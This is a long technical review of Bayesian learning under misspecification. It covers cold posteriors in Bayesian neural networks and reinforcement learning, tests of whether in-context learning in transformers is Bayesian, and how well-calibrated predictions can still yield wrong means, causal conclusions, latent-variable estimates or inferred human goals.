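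As Aitchison notes, Adlam and colleagues suggested in 2020 that Bayesian neural networks overestimate label noise in this way, partly because the labels in standard datasets are so good. Aitchison attributes the quality of the labels to curation. The people who labelled CIFAR-10 were told to leave out doubtful images, and the dataset's creator then checked every label. Aitchison models this as $S$ people labelling each image independently, and assumes the dataset keeps only images on which they all agree. If one person gives label $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, w)$, all of them give it with probability $p(y \mid x, w)^S$. The correct likelihood then has an exponent of $S$, so the apparent cold posterior is roughly the ordinary posterior for a curated dataset.

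The correspondence is only rough, because the full calculation also includes the rejected images. With two classes and three people, an image that each person calls a cat 99% of the time has a 97% chance of getting into the dataset, compared with 25% for an image on which each person is evenly split. The absence of ambiguous images is therefore evidence about the weights, but the usual cold posterior leaves it out. In simulations that also left out the rejected images, the best exponent was close to $S$ but not exactly equal.

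Aitchison tested the theory on photographs from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which about 50 volunteers classify each galaxy. One dataset was a random selection, and the other was curated to contain the galaxies on which volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about three on the curated dataset, but by only about 20% on the random one.

A second test used about 50 labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Cooling helped a lot when the network trained on only the official label for each image, and much less when it trained on all 50. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training on 50 mostly identical labels has almost the same effect as raising the likelihood of one label to the power of 50. Aitchison acknowledges the similarity but argues that a Bayesian should use all the labels.

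In a third test, replacing some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones weakened the cold posterior effect and eventually reversed it. The example in the table predicts the same reversal. This result supports the idea that clean labels matter, but it does not show that they are clean because of curation by unanimous vote. Aitchison also expects other causes to contribute, since cooling helped somewhat even on the random galaxies.

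### Augmented images, priors and better sampling

Wenzel and colleagues augmented the CIFAR-10 images, as is common, by showing the network randomly flipped and shifted copies. A flipped photograph of a dog gives some extra information about dogs, but less than a new photograph would. The standard calculation counts all versions of an image as one example, so a somewhat colder posterior may be reasonable.

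Izmailov and colleagues identify data augmentation as the main cause of the cold posterior effect. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Wenzel and colleagues had reported, with some hesitation, that the effect remained without augmentation, but Izmailov and colleagues read the plot of that experiment as showing nearly optimal performance at temperature $T = 1$.

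They also sampled the posterior far more accurately with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method simulates a particle moving across the posterior, uses the whole dataset at every step, and accepts or rejects each new set of weights to correct the simulation's errors. On CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data with SGD. The method can't easily handle random augmentation, so they used none.

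At $T = 1$, the resulting predictions had better accuracy and log loss than those of both a single SGD network and an ensemble of 50 networks on two sets of photographs and the film reviews. The sampling was imperfect. Independent runs agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but some individual weights differed greatly between runs.

Augmentation cannot explain the disagreement about film reviews, because neither group augmented the text. Izmailov and colleagues varied the temperature on this task with the same type of network and found that $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log loss, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had found the best results at temperatures below 0.2. The two groups used different samplers and different priors. The prior variance was 1/40 for Izmailov and colleagues and 1 for Wenzel and colleagues. Izmailov and colleagues found that performance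 depended only weakly on the prior's variance, which suggests that the samplers explain the disagreement. However, Wenzel and colleagues' checks indicated that their sampler was accurate.

Other experiments suggest there is no single cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with each of those three factors alone. Pitas and Arbel (2022), in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, report that Nabarro and colleagues built a likelihood that properly accounts for augmentation and still saw the effect.

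The evidence about priors is also mixed. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues found that the weights of trained networks include more extreme values than a normal prior would predict. According to Pitas and Arbel, priors based on such data seemed to reduce the effect in smaller networks but increase it in larger ones. Matching the prior more closely to trained weights is therefore not always enough to remove the effect. Those weights come from optimisation, and a distribution that describes them one at a time may still give too much probability to poor functions.

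### Why the best exponent can be above or below 1

Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, proves that misspecification causes a cold posterior effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits. A learner underfits if it could fit both the training data and new data better. For tempering of the likelihood, there is a simple connection. Let $q_\eta$ be the posterior with exponent $\eta$ and $L$ a hypothesis's total log loss on the training data. Then

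$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\eta}[L] = -\mathrm{Var}_{q_\eta}(L)$$

A variance cannot be negative, so a higher exponent never raises the average training loss. If it also reduces the loss on new data, the ordinary posterior was underfitting. This rules out a cold posterior effect in models that already fit too closely, but it does not identify the cause, since a poor prior, data augmentation and an overestimate of label noise can all make a posterior underfit.

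Zhang also shows that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior for a different likelihood and prior. For a classifier, one such pair comes from writing

$$p(y \mid x, w)^{\eta} = \frac{p(y \mid x, w)^{\eta}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, w)^{\eta}} \times \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, w)^{\eta}$$

The fraction is a proper probability for the label. The sum does not depend on which label occurred, so it can become part of the prior. When $\eta$ is above 1, the sum is largest for weights that make confident predictions. In Aitchison's model, with $\eta = S$, the sum is the probability that all the labellers agree. Using a high exponent therefore amounts to assuming less noise and favouring confident networks. This prior is unusual because it depends on the training images. Because the sum also depends on the weights, changing the likelihood alone does not generally reproduce the altered posterior.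 Wenzel and colleagues reject an earlier claim by Wilson and Izmailov that it does.

There is also no general reason why an exponent of 1 should minimise the loss on new data. Pitas and Arbel study a PAC-Bayes bound that allows any positive exponent. On three regression tasks and a set of handwritten digits, the bound closely followed the test log loss as they changed the exponent. They used a simplified posterior and a bound that includes quantities unknown in practice, so the result helps explain the effect but does not provide a way to choose the exponent.

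Whether to raise or lower the exponent depends partly on the prior. An exponent near zero gives forecasts close to those of the prior, and a very high exponent gives forecasts close to those of the best-fitting hypothesis. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the prior gives substantial weight to the flat line, which is the best hypothesis, so relying less on the data helps. In Wenzel and colleagues' image network, a typical draw from the prior assigns most images to the same few classes, and relying less on the data brings the forecasts closer to those of this prior.

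Whether spreading the posterior helps also depends on the kind of misspecification. When the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 2, spreading the posterior weight over more hypotheses corrects the forecast by widening it. If the true value is 0.5, the forecast from a single hypothesis is already too wide, and averaging several makes it wider. A concentrated posterior is then the best available, although its loss of 1.04 nats is well above the true source's 0.73.

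The best exponent may also depend on the measure of success. SafeBayes chooses it so that individual hypotheses perform well, whereas Masegosa and the cold posterior experiments evaluate the averaged forecast. Masegosa criticises SafeBayes for aiming to concentrate on the best hypothesis, but that aim is reasonable for someone who wants to find the true curve. Pitas and Arbel add that the theory behind SafeBayes covers only exponents below 1, so it offers no guidance on cold posteriors.

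Cold posteriors can also be diverse. Each member of a deep ensemble is a single point with no spread around it, as in an extremely cold posterior, but the members still disagree. Wenzel and colleagues likewise averaged predictions from many sets of weights in their cold posteriors. Cooling might remove poor weights around each good solution while keeping the disagreement between solutions, though this is a conjecture. Wenzel and colleagues doubt that Masegosa's analysis fully explains the cold posterior effect.

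### Does the exponent matter with enough data?

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that, with enough data, the choice of exponent makes almost no difference to predictions in a wide range of models. For every exponent between two fixed positive limits, the averaged forecast approaches the forecast of the single best-fitting hypothesis as data accumulate. The theorem holds even if the model is wrong, provided that hypotheses with nearby parameters make similar forecasts and the posterior concentrates fast enough around one best parameter.

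The example with the wrong standard deviation illustrates the theorem. After 100,000 measurements, all exponents from 0.01 to 100 give log losses within 0.002 nats of each other and about 0.8 nats worse than the true source. To keep the spread that matches the true source, the learner would need an exponent of $1/(3n)$, which shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. McLatchie and colleagues' result also covers exponents that shrink more slowly than $1/n$, but this one shrinks too fast. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Masegosa's argument, but shows that no fixed exponent can provide the spread it requires.

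The exponent can still matter in small samples. If a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, three tosses all come up tails 2.7% of the time. The best-fitting hypothesis then gives heads a probability of zero, which is the worst possible forecast. Any finite exponent gives a better one. In a simulation with 100 tosses, McLatchie and colleagues still found some datasets for which the exponent made a visible difference.

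McLatchie and colleagues state that Bayesian neural networks never meet the theorem's conditions. One reason is that a network has no single best setting of its weights, though comparing functions instead of weights might avoid this problem. A lack of data relative to the number of weights is harder to avoid. In a linear regression with $d$ inputs, $n$ examples, a flat prior and a noise variance of 1, posterior uncertainty adds about $d/(\eta n)$ to the variance of a typical forecast. With 1,000 examples and one input, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 reduces this addition from 0.001 to 0.0001, which hardly matters. With 500 inputs, it falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Neural networks often have more weights than examples, although weights that barely affect the output add little uncertainty.

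McLatchie and colleagues suggest that the cold posterior effect may be an example of the pattern they describe. But if their theorem applied to Wenzel and colleagues' networks and the data were sufficient, $T = 1$ would predict about as well as the colder temperatures, and it did much worse. The networks' results still resemble McLatchie and colleagues' simulations, in which forecasts are poor at very low exponents and then barely change once the exponent passes a threshold. The threshold is far below 1 in a simple model with plenty of data, but it may be above 1 in a large network.

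### Cold posteriors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent collects its own data, so a poor estimate of uncertainty can also affect what it learns. Underestimating uncertainty should be especially harmful, because an overconfident agent may never try the best action. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) nevertheless found a cold posterior effect in this setting.

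One study examined deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward from each action. The agent compares this estimate with the reward it receives plus its estimate of future reward from the next situation. The difference is called the temporal difference error. The Bayesian version usually assumes that these errors follow a normal distribution. To explore, the agent samples a network from the posterior and chooses the actions for which that network estimates the highest reward.

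Van der Vaart and colleagues found that lower temperatures gave higher scores on a set of simplified Atari games, even in the game for which they had tuned the agent at $T = 1$. Ten networks at $T = 0$, where the sampler only searches for the most probable weights, also did better than the ordinary posterior on a task designed to test exploration. The researchers used no data augmentation, so it cannot have caused these improvements.

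van der Vaart and colleagues then tested the prior. The weights of trained networks had more extreme values than a normal distribution allows, and a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted them much better. Changing the prior to a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation improved the scores at $T = 1$ without any further tuning. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks improved them again, and almost closed the gap between $T = 1$ and $T = 0$ in three games. The better priors had little effect at $T = 0$. This is stronger evidence for the prior as a cause than Fortuin and colleagues' mixed results, since the fitted prior worked on games that had played no part in fitting it.

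Statistical tests rejected the normal distribution assumed for the temporal difference errors in all 19 environments, along with a logistic alternative. If both the game and the agent's best actions are fully predictable, a perfect agent's errors contain no randomness, so the assumed noise is too high, which is the same kind of mistake as overestimating label noise.

To test the likelihood, van der Vaart and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with one fitted to the errors of an already trained agent. In one game the new agent learned nothing, and in the others the ordinary posterior now did better than $T = 0$. However, all these agents scored much lower than those with a fitted prior and the false normal likelihood. This is probably because the fitted likelihood had a very sharp peak, which makes training difficult, and because it described a trained agent's errors, which are much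 less spread out than a new agent's.

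## Do language models learn from their prompts like Bayesians with a wrong prior?

Training a network to predict sequences from many tasks should make its forecasts match those of a Bayesian whose prior is the mixture of tasks in the training data. Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one with probability 0.8. A network learns from millions of sequences of tosses, each from one coin picked at random. Of the sequences that start with two heads, 76.5% continue with a third, so a network that minimises log loss must forecast 0.765 after two heads. Under Bayes' rule, two heads make the 0.8 coin 16 times as probable as the other, and averaging the two probabilities of heads with those weights also gives 0.765. The network need not apply Bayes' rule or represent the two coins, because the posterior predictive is how often each outcome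 follows the earlier ones.

The hypotheses here are tasks, so the argument doesn't require training to resemble sampling from a posterior over weights, and the debate about cold posteriors doesn't affect it.

### Minimising log loss over many tasks

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, prove the general result in a few lines. Let $D$ be the examples in a prompt, $x$ a new input, $y$ its correct output and $q$ the network's forecast. If $p$ is the distribution that generates the training data, the expected log loss is

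$$\mathbb{E}_{x,D}\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x,D))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x,D),\, q(\cdot \mid x,D)\big)\big]$$

The entropy term is the same for every network. The KL term falls to zero when the network's forecast equals

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{t} p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D),$$

where the sum runs over tasks $t$. This is the posterior predictive, with each task's frequency in training as its prior probability. The network reaches it only if some setting of its weights can compute it and training finds that setting.

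Müller and colleagues used this result to build prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained on artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior. Given a real dataset as its prompt, such a network predicts new points in a single pass. For a Gaussian process, where the exact posterior predictive is known, the network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the correct ones. For a Gaussian process variant with no exact formula, it had a lower log loss than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster than either. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) lists tabular data and causal inference among the current uses of these networks.

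A similar check in *Universal priors* (2026) also found that a transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator for its training distribution. On inputs longer than those in training, a tempered posterior fitted its behaviour better than a standard one.

These results concern prompts that the training distribution could plausibly produce. The proof establishes much less about other prompts, because the loss is an average and rare sequences hardly affect it. In the box-of-coins example, exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses would occur about once in 60 billion training sequences. If a user tosses a fair coin and gives the network the results, the exact Bayesian forecast swings between the two false hypotheses, as in the earlier example with two equally bad coins. But the network has almost no training on such sequences, so minimising the loss does not force it to make that forecast, and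 it could do better or worse.

### An early account for language models

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that each document in a language model's unlabelled training text has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs which text is likely to come next. To predict the document well, the model has to infer the concept from the text so far. It can then do the same with a prompt. If the prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, the model infers the pattern and continues with "Polish".

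Such a prompt is unusual even when its concept is familiar, because biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that inference can still succeed if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural jump between examples can offset. If an example favours the right concept over a rival by 3 nats and the jump offsets at most 2 of them, the right concept gains at least 1 nat per example. With enough examples, the model's most likely answer is correct. The theorem doesn't show that the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

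The proof explicitly assumes realizability, meaning that the prompt's concept belongs to the family that produced the training text. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples when prompts came from those concepts, but in-context learning failed when they came from five new ones. A Bayesian whose prior covered only the training concepts would behave this way, but training on five concepts does little to make a network learn anything more general.

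### Solving tasks outside the training mixture

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks, $M$. Each task was a list of eight numbers, $w$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an input $x$, another list of eight random numbers, the output was $w \cdot x$ plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The prompt contained up to 16 examples from one task, and a transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. The $M$ tasks stayed fixed during training, but the inputs and noise were new each time.

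They compared the transformer with two exact Bayesian predictors. One has a prior limited to the $M$ training tasks. It estimates $w$ by averaging them, with weights

$$\text{weight}(w_i) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The other predictor is ridge regression, which is exactly Bayesian for a normal prior over all possible tasks:

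$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

For a new task, the prior over training tasks is misspecified. Given many examples, a Bayesian predictor with this prior would settle on the closest training task. Even with 32,768 training tasks in eight dimensions, the closest is typically about 0.9 units away, which adds about 0.8 to the squared error. Ridge regression isn't restricted to the training tasks, so its error keeps falling with more examples.

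With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the Bayesian predictor for those tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below it, more training on the same tasks moved the transformer's predictions away from ridge regression, as one would expect if it were learning its training tasks better. Above the threshold, more training moved them closer to ridge regression, and the transformer solved new tasks about as well as the best possible predictor.

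The researchers also replaced each training task in the Bayesian's prior with a range of similar tasks, and chose the width of the range that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so a blurred memory of the training tasks does not explain its performance. The number of training tasks needed was also modest, rising from about $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ as the dimension rose from 8 to 32, although the number needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension.

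Raventós and colleagues call the network's behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because a Bayesian predictor whose prior covered only the training tasks would have had a lower training loss. Müller and colleagues' proof describes a network that has reached the minimum training loss, and this one stopped at a different solution. But that solution is also Bayesian inference, with a broader prior that is the correct one for new tasks.

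The network can also generalise beyond the region its training tasks came from. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied an angle from 15° to 180° to control how different the training tasks could be. With 2,048 training tasks, the error on tasks at 175° became low once the training angle exceeded about 120°. A Bayesian whose prior covered only the training region would give those tasks zero probability. At smaller angles, some networks did well on new tasks inside the training region but badly on tasks outside it.

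### Memorising and generalising strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*) use a trade-off between fit and complexity to explain why training would produce a predictor with a higher training loss. They trained transformers on a version of the regression problem, on a classification problem, and on sequences of balls drawn from urns with unknown proportions. In all three, the networks mostly behaved like one of two predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over only the training tasks, and the generalising predictor has a prior over the whole distribution the tasks came from.

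They model the network's forecast as a weighted average of the two. The weights follow from treating training itself as a Bayesian comparison of strategies:

$$\log\frac{\text{weight of memorising}}{\text{weight of generalising}} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the sizes of compressed files containing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so $K_M$ grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the complexity term is larger and the network generalises. If the memorising predictor has a lower loss, the first term eventually exceeds the complexity term, so a network can lose its ability to solve new tasks with further training. If $\alpha$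 were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would mean the switch happens after four times as many steps.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each set of 11 training runs. For regression, the resulting forecasts explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs, and the fit was similarly close on the other problems. The fit is weaker evidence for the theory in some classification runs, because they had to multiply one file size by five to match the results. With a constant learning rate, the networks also stopped short of full memorisation, which the formula does not predict.

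The weights in this formula stay fixed while the network reads a prompt, whereas a full Bayesian would update them too. Suppose the memorising predictor allows only coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and the generalising predictor has a uniform prior over every bias. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the evidence favours the generalising predictor by about 600 million to one, enough to reverse even a million-to-one initial preference for memorising. The formula's success on prompts from the training tasks does not show whether networks make this correction on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues list predictions for new tasks as further work.

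They also dispute Raventós and colleagues' threshold. Above it, they found that the network moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorising one, so they expect it to memorise eventually. However, the networks trained on the most tasks did not switch to memorising within 100,000 steps, and the formula allows the switch to take extremely long when the two predictors make nearly the same forecasts. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) instead proposes a critical number of tasks above which a network never starts to memorise, and two ways of estimating that number gave consistent results. The mathematical analysis in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks, and falls throughout when there are many. When training time is limited,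 it makes little difference whether a network would never memorise or would only do so extremely late.

### The martingale test

Nobody knows the prior of a deployed language model, but some properties hold for every Bayesian who treats the order of the data as irrelevant. One is the martingale property, which Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used as a test. Given the first $n$ observations, the forecast for the next one must equal the forecast for any later one:

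$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$$

Suppose a learner with a uniform prior has seen 35 heads in 50 tosses and forecasts heads with probability 0.692. If it draws an imaginary 51st toss from its own forecast and updates on the result, its forecast rises to 0.698 after heads or falls to 0.679 after tails. The expected forecast is still 0.692, because an imaginary toss contains no new information about the coin.

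Falck and colleagues use a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have been treated to show why this matters in practice. A company might ask a language model to fill in the missing results, then use those results to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates results, the decision can depend on the order in which it fills in the patients.

The researchers tested Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The prompts contained coin tosses, numbers from a normal distribution, or short statements about patients' symptoms and diseases. Each model generated many continuations, and the researchers compared the statistics of these continuations with those of an exact Bayesian.

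| Data | Observations in the prompt | Generated observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
| Normal numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear failures in all models tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient statements | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

Falck and colleagues also measured how fast the models' uncertainty about a fair coin shrank as the prompt grew. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the uncertainty shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference implies, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident with few observations. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer. Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

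Some failures on long continuations are to be expected because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each step has a 22% chance of departing within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept the continuations fairly short and removed outliers. Failures on the shorter continuations are better evidence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been tuned to follow instructions, which the researchers suggest may explain why they did worse than GPT-3 on coin tosses. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

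The conclusion is too broad, because a Bayesian who thinks order might matter can fail the test. Suppose someone gives equal prior weight to a fair coin and to a machine that alternates strictly between heads and tails, starting with heads. After one head and one tail, the machine has a posterior probability of 0.8. The forecast for heads is 0.9 on the next toss and 0.1 on the one after. These forecasts follow Bayes' rule but violate the martingale property. Order often matters in ordinary text, so a Bayesian over a language model's training text would give such patterns some weight. The failures therefore rule out the exact inference that Falck and colleagues specify, in which order is irrelevant. A user who knows that order is irrelevant still has reason to worry, because the model's forecasts are inconsistent with that.

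### How large are the violations?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that a failed test means little without a measure of how much the deviation worsens the model's forecasts. They use the model's extra log loss compared with a Bayesian reference. If the correct forecast is 0.69 and the model gives 0.65, its log loss on that toss is only about 0.004 nats higher on average. They found that the models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian posterior predictive than to those of the single best-fitting hypothesis, especially with few examples.

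They attribute the sensitivity to order largely to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position. Müller and colleagues had left it out of their networks, so the order of the examples had no effect. But removing the effect of order does not always restore Bayesian behaviour. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) studied transformers that repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards. They earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that draws a hypothesis from the posterior and picks the best option under it. Yet they failed martingale tests, even after a change to the architecture made the order of past results irrelevant. With 5,000 samples, such a test can detect small errors, so a transformer can fail it without losing much reward.

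Training can also reduce violations of the martingale property. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning language models with an objective that penalises drift in their forecasts greatly reduced drift on sets of multiple-choice questions. More consistent forecasts are not necessarily better, however. A model that forecasts heads with probability 0.5 after every sequence of coin flips satisfies the martingale property perfectly but learns nothing from the flips.

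Newer tests extend the idea to questions without a known correct posterior. *Martingale Score* (2025) checks whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change during reasoning. If a model that starts at 70% usually ends at 80%, it should have started higher. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) first checks whether a model's probabilities for future events are consistent with each other, since inconsistent probabilities cannot come from any prior.

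### Bayesian with respect to which prior?

Researchers who train small transformers on synthetic tasks can choose the prior in advance and compare the network's forecasts directly with those of exact Bayesian inference. These networks can come close to exact Bayesian inference over their training tasks. When trained on enough different tasks, they can instead behave like Bayesians with a broader prior that is no longer misspecified for the new tasks. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that agreement between forecasts does not show that gradient descent performs Bayesian updating on the weights, and that Xie and colleagues' theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

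The evidence indicates only that the behavior of large deployed models resembles Bayesian inference in some tests. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks or count them, so nobody can tell whether a given model is above or below a threshold like theirs. It is also impossible to compute what an exact Bayesian would forecast for the training text.

The claim that a language model is Bayesian has almost no content without an independent description of the prior. Multiplying a model's successive forecasts gives a probability for every possible text, and a learner with all its prior weight on that distribution would make the same forecasts, whatever they were. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. The answer matters for predicting failures, because more examples in the prompt will not teach a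 model a new task if its effective prior covers only its training tasks, but they may if the prior is broader. So far, the only way to find out which kind of prior a model has is to test it on the new task.

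## What can go wrong even when average predictions are good?

A Bayesian's total log loss stays close to that of the best hypothesis even if every hypothesis is false, but many uses of a model depend on more than total log loss. According to the essay by MIRI, this bound on loss does not guarantee that the posterior converges or that the model's probabilities are calibrated. It also does not guarantee that the model gets statistics such as the mean, latent variables (quantities that a model includes but nobody observes), or causal structure right.

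The learner with two equally bad coins shows the first two failures. It switches between the two coins forever, and it usually predicts a probability of heads near 0.25 or 0.75 even though the real coin is fair.

An estimated mean can be wrong by any amount because rare outcomes hardly affect log loss. Suppose a machine never fails, but the best available hypothesis gives each day a one-in-a-million chance of a failure that costs $1 billion. Over a million days, its total log loss is only about one nat higher than that of the true distribution, yet it implies an expected cost of $1,000 a day instead of zero. If the hypothesis set the cost of a failure at $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $1 million a day and the log loss would be the same.

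Causal conclusions can be wrong even when forecasts are as good as possible. Suppose half the patients in a hospital are severely ill, and doctors give a drug mostly to them.

| Patients | Share given the drug | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Mildly ill | 20% | 90% | 80% |

Overall, 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated ones. A learner whose hypotheses leave out severity will predict exactly these rates. The predictions are well calibrated, and no forecaster who sees only the treatment can do better. But anyone who takes the difference as the drug's effect will conclude that the drug lowers the recovery rate by 14 percentage points, when it actually raises it by 10. Log loss on the hospital's records cannot reveal this mistake, because it doesn't test what would happen if doctors treated everyone.

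### Quantities that nobody observes

In 2017, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that misspecification is a much greater danger to estimates of latent variables than to predictions. People can check predictions against what happens, and a false model that passes may be good enough. They can't check estimates of a latent variable this way, and fitting a false model can distort those estimates to compensate for the model's faults.

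For example, suppose several graders score each essay in a large collection. Each score is the sum of the essay's quality, an error that all the graders share (perhaps they all dislike untidy handwriting), and a separate error for each grader. Each of these three components has a variance of 1. The learner's model leaves out the shared error, but it can still fit the scores perfectly by giving quality a variance of 2, and its forecast of the next grader's score is the best possible.

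However, its estimates of quality are no better than guessing the average quality for every essay. With 100 graders, the model's standard error is 0.1, but the actual error is typically 1, and its 95% intervals contain the true quality about 15% of the time. Adding more graders would narrow the intervals without improving the estimates.

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. The learner can't observe goals directly, so it needs a model of how goals lead to choices. Suppose someone picks cake over fruit 70% of the time when the cake is nearer. In a common model, the odds of choosing cake over fruit are the exponential of the difference in their values, so the learner infers that the person values cake 0.85 units more. If the person actually has a 1.5-unit bias towards whichever option is nearer, they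 value fruit 0.65 units more than cake. The learner's forecasts are correct as long as the cake stays nearer. If the fruit is nearer, the learner still forecasts cake 70% of the time, but the person picks it only about 10% of the time. An assistant that acted on the inferred goal would bring the person cake even though they prefer fruit.

Some errors in the choice model are harmless. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2023 that a learner can be wrong about how consistently a person picks the better option and still rank outcomes correctly, because this error only changes the scale of the inferred values. Mistakes about how much the person discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, are not harmless in general. Suppose someone values tomorrow's rewards at 40% of today's, and so takes one biscuit today over two tomorrow. A learner that assumes 90% will conclude that they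 value two biscuits less than 1.11 times as much as one. In later work, Skalse and Abate found that even fairly mild errors in the choice model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals.

A richer class of choice models does not automatically solve the problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a learner cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes using behaviour alone, even if it favours simple explanations. In the cake example, the data from one table setting fit both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, the learner needs either observations with the fruit nearer or outside knowledge about human biases.

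### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

Bayesian averaging can also do worse than a single network when inputs change after training. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues sampled networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the accurate method that had given good results at temperature 1, and tested them on images with noise and other corruptions. The networks' averaged predictions were often worse than those of one network trained to find the most probable weights.

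They traced the problem to weights about which the training data contain no information. In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value 0. A weight that multiplies a corner pixel therefore has no effect on the training loss, and its posterior is the same as its prior. The most probable value under a normal prior centred on zero is zero, so the single network ignores the corners, but each network drawn from the posterior has random weights there.

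Suppose 100 corner pixels in a damaged image each have a value of 0.5, and the prior on each weight has a variance of 1. The corners then add a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 to the input of each unit they connect to. If the output unit of a simple classifier would otherwise have an input of 3, the single network gives the right label a probability of 95%. The average over the posterior gives it about 71%, which raises the log loss from 0.05 to 0.34 nats.

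In this one-layer example, the averaged forecast still gives the right label the most probability. In a deeper network, the disturbance can also change the predicted label, because it does not cancel out after passing through nonlinear units. For example, a ReLU unit with an input of 0 normally outputs 0, but with this disturbance its average output is about 2.

The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs stays constant during training, even if each input varies. If two pixels are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights. A corruption that makes the pixels differ will then make the predictions depend on the difference between the weights, which the data left undetermined. Many approximations to the posterior that need less computation avoid the problem because they do not reproduce the prior's full spread in these directions.

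Strictly speaking, the fault is in the prior, because the hypothesis class includes networks that ignore the corners, but more images with black corners would not correct it. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior with less variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary, and found that it made the networks more robust to many kinds of corruption. This prior encodes the assumption that a pixel that never varied in training does not matter, which is reasonable when the corruption is random noise but would be wrong if the corners later carried useful information.

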